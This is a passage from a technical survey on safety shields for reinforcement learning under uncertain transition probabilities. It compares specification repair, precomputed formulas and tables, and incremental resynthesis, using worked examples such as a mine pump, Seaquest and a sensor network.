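All these systems need someone to say in advance what might vary. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that instead repairs the specification when the environment breaks an assumption, then synthesises a new shield. GR(1) is a restricted form of temporal logic, a language for rules about what happens over time. The restriction allows synthesis in polynomial time, which Georgescu and colleagues consider fast enough to use during deployment.

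Their standard example is a pump in a mine. It must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The original specification assumes that the two never occur together. If they do, the old shield no longer guarantees anything, so the system pauses the agent and makes a repair:

1. A learning program weakens the assumption until it fits the observation.
2. A synthesis program checks whether a controller can still satisfy all the rules. Here it can't, because the pump would have to be on and off at once.
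3. The learning program weakens the rules as well. The pump now has to run only if the water is high and there is no methane.
4. The synthesis program computes a new shield.

In tests where methane and high water coincided, the repaired shield satisfied the new rules in every episode. A fixed shield that enforced the old rules whenever possible, and left the choice to the agent when they conflicted, never satisfied the new rules for a whole episode. The fixed shield's return was slightly higher, at −747 compared with −765 for the repaired shield.

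Repair can handle changes that nobody listed beforehand, but it can begin only after the assumption fails. Someone also has to decide which rule may be weakened. Weakening the methane rule instead would also have resolved the conflict, but it would have risked an explosion.

Their other test shows how little a parametric shield may need if the designer does anticipate a change. In the video game Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The original specification assumes that it uses one unit of oxygen per step, but once the supply has fallen to 48 units it starts to use two. The fixed shield failed in every test episode and the repaired one in none. Since the submarine rises four positions per step, it can reach the surface from depth D with oxygen to spare if

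$$\text{oxygen} > \frac{r\,D}{4},$$

where r is its consumption per step. A shield that used this inequality would only have had to replace r = 1 with r = 2. Even from the maximum depth of 92, the submarine would then need only 46 of its 48 units.

### Is there a shield for parametric MDPs?

A shield computed once for a parametric MDP would have to handle random transitions, accept continuous parameters and avoid solving the model again at run time. Each of the systems above lacks at least one of these properties:

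| System | What is left open | Random transitions | Work after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | bounds on physical quantities | no | evaluate a formula |
| Corsi and colleagues | set of obstacles | no | combine shields, remove dead ends |
| Kwon and colleagues | hidden physical values | no | fit weights, predict next states |
| Borquez and colleagues | system and environment factors | no | look up a safety function |
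| Andriushchenko and colleagues | member of a finite family | yes | look up a policy |
| Georgescu and colleagues | assumptions and rules | no | synthesise a new shield |

Corsi and colleagues also name three works on shields that adapt when environment probabilities or other model parameters are unknown. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* synthesises a new shield at regular intervals. The second work is by Feng and colleagues, and the third, by Waga and colleagues, concerns black-box environments, for which no model is available in advance. None of the works discussed here presents a shield computed as a function of a parametric MDP's transition probabilities, though one may exist elsewhere.

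Feng and colleagues do mention the possibility of computing a shield in advance for every model that might arise, but object that this makes the scaling problems of model checking even worse. Their own alternative, a proof written by a person, would be easy to adapt to the corridor. The risk of going short once and long afterwards rises with p, so the earlier formula for it also works with an upper bound p̄ on the slip probability. The shield can allow "short" if

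$$0.05\,\bar p + 0.95\,\bar p^2 \le 0.1.$$

This argument holds for every p̄ and every true p below it, so the learner only has to update p̄ and evaluate the inequality. It depends on knowing that going long is a good fallback. In a model with thousands of states, someone would first have to find a fallback policy and bound its risk for all parameter values. Parametric model checking is meant to automate this work.

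## When does one computation cost less than many?

Computing a shield in advance saves time only if the learner updates it often enough. Let C be the time for the computation in advance, r the time for one resynthesis, and ℓ the time it takes to evaluate a finished formula or look up a table entry. With N updates, computing once is cheaper if

$$N > \frac{C}{r-\ell}.$$

Junges and colleagues needed 854 seconds to partition the parameter space of one NAND model to 98% coverage. For a learner that updates its shield ten times, computing such a partition once would save time only if each resynthesis took more than 85 seconds. If a resynthesis takes one second, the learner needs about 854 updates before the partition saves time.

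A table saves time roughly when the number of updates exceeds the number of solves needed to build it. The software solves a lifted model for every box it checks, which takes at least as long as solving the ordinary model once. A larger model slows both down, so the threshold hardly depends on model size. In the corridor, computing an upper and a lower bound for each of the 11 boxes takes 22 solves in total. With separate slip probabilities at the start and the edge, the loop checked 225 boxes, which took 450 solves.

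There is no such simple rule for formulas, but Dehnert and colleagues remark that for a moderate number of parameter values, it is faster to check the model separately at each value than to compute a formula. In one of their tests, on a Crowds model with two million states and two parameters, computing a formula took 14 seconds and checking the same property with fixed numbers took one second. The break-even point is therefore around 14 updates, though the times are rounded to whole seconds and exclude building the model. They also cover only one formula, whereas a shield needs one for every action in every state.

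N is the total number of updates, by any agent, that use the result. A hundred robots with the same model but different floors can share one table, and so can a researcher's hundred repetitions of the same experiment. If each robot or repetition updates its shield ten times, N is 1,000.

The rule compares total computing time, but the wait for each answer may matter more in a running system. The agent can keep acting during a slow update if its shield guards against a whole confidence region. The old shield remains valid until the new one is ready, because the true values lie in the old region too. The delay only makes the shield more cautious than necessary in the meantime. This doesn't hold if the environment itself has changed.

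### Software that checks itself while it runs

The best evidence for precomputed formulas comes from self-adaptive software, which monitors itself and changes its configuration when conditions change. In *Run-Time Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli (2011) argue that ordinary model checkers are poorly suited to analysing a running system. They propose computing formulas before deployment and inserting measured values later.

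A later journal article, by Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi, in *Supporting Self-adaptation via Quantitative Verification and Sensitivity Analysis at Run Time*, applies this to a wireless sensor network. A new sensor has to receive schedules that the network sends every T milliseconds, and each one arrives with probability p. A large T generally saves energy, but also keeps the sensor's radio on for longer while it joins. The expected radio time in milliseconds is

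$$f(T,p) = \frac{T - 855p + 1035p^2 - 1000p^3}{p^3},$$

and it should stay below 10 seconds. With T = 5,600, it is 9.9 seconds at p = 0.8 but 24 seconds at p = 0.6. The formula also shows how to fix this, because at p = 0.6 the limit holds if T is below about 2,500.

The sensor has an 8 MHz processor and 10 kilobytes of working memory. It can't run a model checker, but it evaluates the formula in less than a millisecond. Precomputation is therefore worthwhile for such a device even if the formula takes hours to find and the sensor uses it only twice.

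Filieri and colleagues measured the preparation time for larger models, using random Markov chains with five transitions from each state. With 100 states and up to 45 parameters, their solver never took more than five minutes, while the standard solver in the mathematics program Maple needed over four hours in the worst case. With 200 states and up to 100 parameters, the longest runs took roughly 25 minutes. PARAM took more than five hours on every chain with more than 80 states, even with only ten uncertain transitions, but Filieri and colleagues had switched off its merging of equivalent states to compare only the algebra.

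The evaluation experiment used 128 other random chains with 50 to 500 states. Each had about 40 parameters, all in the transitions of four states. The running times of the model checkers PRISM and MRMC grew quickly with the number of states. Evaluating the formula took almost the same time for every size and was orders of magnitude faster.

If preparing the formula takes five minutes, an ordinary check 100 milliseconds and an evaluation of the formula one millisecond, the formula saves time overall after about 3,000 updates. A server that updates its estimates every second reaches that number in less than an hour, but a learner that updates its shield only ten times never does.

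Those evaluation times are for floating-point numbers. Filieri and colleagues used exact fractions to compute the formulas, then used Maple to rewrite the formulas in a form less prone to rounding errors. The exact arithmetic that Junges and colleagues recommend would be slower.

A formula also has useful derivatives, which the break-even rule ignores. One of Filieri and colleagues' examples is a web application that fails to answer a request if the web server is unavailable, or if the file server or the database has too many connections. In the conditions they consider, it answers about 96% of requests. The derivative of this probability is −0.97 with respect to the web server's failure probability, −0.45 with respect to the file server's and −0.10 with respect to the database's, so reducing the web server's failure probability by a given amount helps most. A learner could similarly use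 derivatives to find which unknown probability it should measure more accurately.

The method assumes that developers know in advance which probabilities may change, and that these are a small share of all the probabilities in the model. Filieri and colleagues call the approach impractical if every transition varies. A learner that starts without any probabilities faces this problem unless many transitions share a few parameters.

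### Models with choices

These results concern Markov chains, which involve no search for the safest action. In *Further Steps Towards Efficient Runtime Verification*, Filieri and Ghezzi extend the method to quantities such as energy use, but still only for chains, and the journal article leaves MDPs to future work. In *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues object that the formula method blows up exponentially on MDPs and can't handle changes to the transition graph.

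Their own method instead reduces the computation needed for resynthesis. It uses policy iteration, which starts with a policy, computes its risks, switches to a safer action wherever there is one, and repeats the last two steps until no action changes. After a change in the model, the software starts from the previous best policy. If that policy is still the best, one round is enough. In the corridor, "long" is the safest action at all three estimates of the first training run (0.5, 0.313 and 0.269), so neither resynthesis would need to switch any action.

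The gains from reuse varied in experiments by Forejt and colleagues. For a consensus protocol with 1,000 to 5,000 states, solving a series of 40 versions took 33.6 seconds from scratch and 23.2 seconds with reuse. For a network protocol with three to six million states, reuse cut the total for 11 versions from 9,334 to 4,218 seconds. On one of the largest communication models, reuse was slightly slower than starting over. The experiments changed settings such as the number of messages, not the probabilities, so a learner's gains may differ. New estimates change the model's numbers but not its graph, which should favour reuse.

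Any such gain lowers r and raises the number of updates needed before a formula or table saves time. At 0.84 seconds per solve, the average for the consensus protocol without reuse, nine resyntheses take about 7.6 seconds. A precomputed shield is faster only if the whole computation takes less time than that.

### How often a learner updates its shield

The experiments of Brorholt and colleagues show how many updates a learner may need. They use five small environments:

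| Environment | States | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | keep a vertical distance from a plane that changes altitude at random |
| Antlion | 400 | walk around a predator, with slips towards it that become more likely nearby |
| Sinkholes | 400 | reach one of several goals without falling into a hole |
| Crossroads | 202 | choose between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk at every step |
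| Gravity | 2,000 | visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it |

Brorholt and colleagues test 21 configurations and repeat each run 100 times. By default, the shield allows a risk of 5% over the next 100 steps and is updated every 1,000 episodes. A run of 10,000 episodes, such as the one they show for the antlion environment, therefore needs an initial shield and nine resyntheses. They don't say how many seconds an update takes.

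If updates are expensive, one might expect learners to update less often than would be ideal, in which case a lookup table would help by making more frequent updates affordable. The comparison of different delays gives little support for this. The columns give the number of episodes between updates, and each cell shows the reward of the final policy and the probability that it produces an unsafe episode:

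| Environment | 250 episodes | 500 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 1,500 episodes | 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94 / 12.9% | 14.99 / 10.5% | 14.89 / 8.3% | 14.81 / 7.8% | 14.72 / 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74 / 9.7% | −10.46 / 11.0% | 5.27 / 4.5% | 6.17 / 3.7% | 6.06 / 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71 / 5.4% | 84.78 / 4.1% | 57.05 / 3.6% | 54.40 / 3.6% | 57.93 / 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 5.12 / 0.0% | 5.12 / 0.0% | 5.12 / 0.0% | 5.12 / 0.0% | 5.12 / 0.0% |
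| Gravity | −2.32 / 0.0% | 2.95 / 1.9% | 8.27 / 3.9% | 11.02 / 3.5% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

In the aircraft environment, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 nearly doubles the probability of an unsafe episode and barely changes the reward. In the antlion environment, frequent updates increase the risk and lower the reward. They clearly raise the reward only in the sinkholes environment, where they also slightly increase the risk. In the gravity environment, the most frequent updates lead to perfectly safe policies that earn almost no reward. Even if updates took no time, updating every 250 episodes would probably not be the best choice in most of these environments.

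Brorholt and colleagues don't explain why frequent updates can do harm, but their results in the aircraft environment suggest one reason. The agent settles early on an imperfect route and then collects most of its data there. The route therefore looks safer than states the agent has hardly visited, and the shield keeps the agent on it even if a safer one exists. An earlier update might make the agent commit to such a route on even less data.

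Updating the shield can also disrupt learning by temporarily lowering the reward, as in the antlion, sinkholes and gravity environments. The first update, after 1,000 episodes, matters most. Until then, every action looks unsafe and the shield relies on its fallback, so the update usually produces a very different shield. The reward recovers only as the agent's policy adapts to the new set of permitted actions. A lookup table would switch between the same two shields at the same moment, so it would cause the same drop.

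Most of the improvement in the estimates also comes from this first update. In every environment except aircraft, the shield rarely uses its fallback after one or two updates, unless the learner combines Hoeffding intervals with a cautious shield, because those intervals sometimes remain too wide. The later updates that would help offset the initial computation of a precomputed shield may therefore change little.

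The choice of estimator also determines which kind of precomputed shield a learner could use. Of the three estimators that Brorholt and colleagues compare, one gives a single best guess for each probability. This guess can be substituted directly into a formula, but in the antlion run it leads to an agent that hardly leaves the area around the start. The other two give intervals, one using Hoeffding's inequality and the other updating a prior interval without a statistical guarantee. With intervals, the learner needs a table of regions or has to solve the model again, because evaluating a formula at one point doesn't bound the risk over a region.

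Shields based on the worst case within the intervals don't always lead to safer policies than optimistic shields do. In the aircraft environment, the optimistic shield lets the agent try unfamiliar states until experience shows that they are dangerous, so the agent is less likely to get stuck on a poor route.

Since all three estimators treat every state–action pair separately, a table for one of these environments would need at least one dimension for each pair with an uncertain outcome. A table with a single parameter could require less computation than resynthesis even within one run. In the corridor, it takes 22 solves, while a learner that updates every 250 episodes needs 39 resyntheses in 10,000 episodes. A table with hundreds of parameters would require more computation than resynthesis for any realistic number of updates. Precomputing a shield for the antlion environment would therefore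 require an assumption that reduces the number of parameters, such as a single formula for how the probability of slipping depends on the distance to the predator.

### Which changes force a new computation

The break-even rule assumes that the precomputed result lasts for all N updates. If it pays off after 450 updates but becomes unusable after 100, the time is wasted. How long it lasts depends on what changes:

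| Change | Formula | Table of regions |
|---|---|---|
| New estimate in a settled region | evaluate | look up |
| New estimate in an undecided region | evaluate | split the box or solve the ordinary model |
| New threshold | compare again | look up if it stores bounds, though more entries may be undecided |
| New horizon | compute again | compute again |
| New transition | compute again | compute again |
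| Wrong form of the probabilities | compute again | compute again |

The estimate can fall in an undecided region more often than the region's size suggests. In the corridor, five cuts leave only about 3% of the parameter space undecided for the action "short", the values between 0.28125 and 0.3125. But the estimate starts at 0.5 and moves towards the true value of 0.2, so it has to get past this interval. After 1,000 episodes, with 30 trials, the estimate is in the interval if the robot has slipped exactly five times, which has a probability of 17%. After 60 trials, it is in the interval if the robot has slipped 13, 14 or 15 times, which has a total probability of 29%.

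If the learner then solves the ordinary model, it saves no computation on that update. If this happened in 29% of all updates, the learner would need about 40% more updates to make up for the initial computation. It can make this happen less often by splitting the undecided box and keeping the results, since the next estimate will probably be close by.

A designer may well want to change **the horizon**, because it can greatly affect safety and reward. In the crossroads environment, a shield that checks up to 75 steps ahead lets the agent take the rewarding road, and 40.1% of the final policy's episodes are unsafe, compared with none at 100 steps. In the gravity environment, extending the horizon from 6 to 200 steps lowers the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also lowers the reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

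For a Markov chain, the software builds the bounded formulas one step at a time, so if it has kept the formulas for 100 steps, it can extend the horizon without starting over. Shorter horizons need no extra computation if it stores their formulas along the way, but each stored horizon takes up memory.

Transitions that appear and transitions that vanish are not equally dangerous. Suppose the robot discovers that a gust of wind can blow it straight from s into the fall. The formula p²/(1 − p + p²) has no symbol for this transition, so it understates the risk whatever value the learner inserts for p. A designer who suspects such a transition can give it its own parameter from the start, but each extra parameter increases the computation needed for the formula or table.

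If a transition's probability drops to zero, the formula can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it. Suppose a robot stands on a loose stone that gives way with probability q in each step and otherwise holds. If q is positive, the stone will give way eventually, and the formula for the risk is q/(1 − (1 − q)) = q/q = 1. If q is zero, the true risk is zero, but the simplified formula still gives one.

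The error can go in only one direction: the risk over an endless run can drop suddenly when q reaches zero, but it can't jump upwards. This is because the risk within a fixed number of steps changes smoothly with q, and the risk over an endless run is at least as high as each of these bounded risks.

When the graph changes, software by Forejt and colleagues can speed up rebuilding the model by identifying the states a new setting affects and re-examining only those. In the best case, this reduced the time for building a series of models from 2,352 to 193 seconds. The model still has to be solved afterwards.

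A wrong form of the probabilities is harder to notice, because the formula still gives plausible numbers. Suppose a designer assumes that the ant slips towards the predator with probability c/d, where d is the distance between them, but the true probability is c/d². If the ant has mostly walked at distance 4 and slipped in 5% of its steps, the assumed form gives c = 0.2 and a slip probability of 20% at distance 1, where the true probability is 80%. No value of c fits the data at both distances, so the designer has to change the expression and compute the shield again.

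The designer could also allow for both possibilities by using c₁/d + c₂/d², with two unknowns. The same shield would then remain usable even if the simpler assumption turned out to be wrong. But this doubles the number of parameters, which for a table can mean hundreds of solves instead of a few dozen, and the extra work is unnecessary if the simpler assumption is right.
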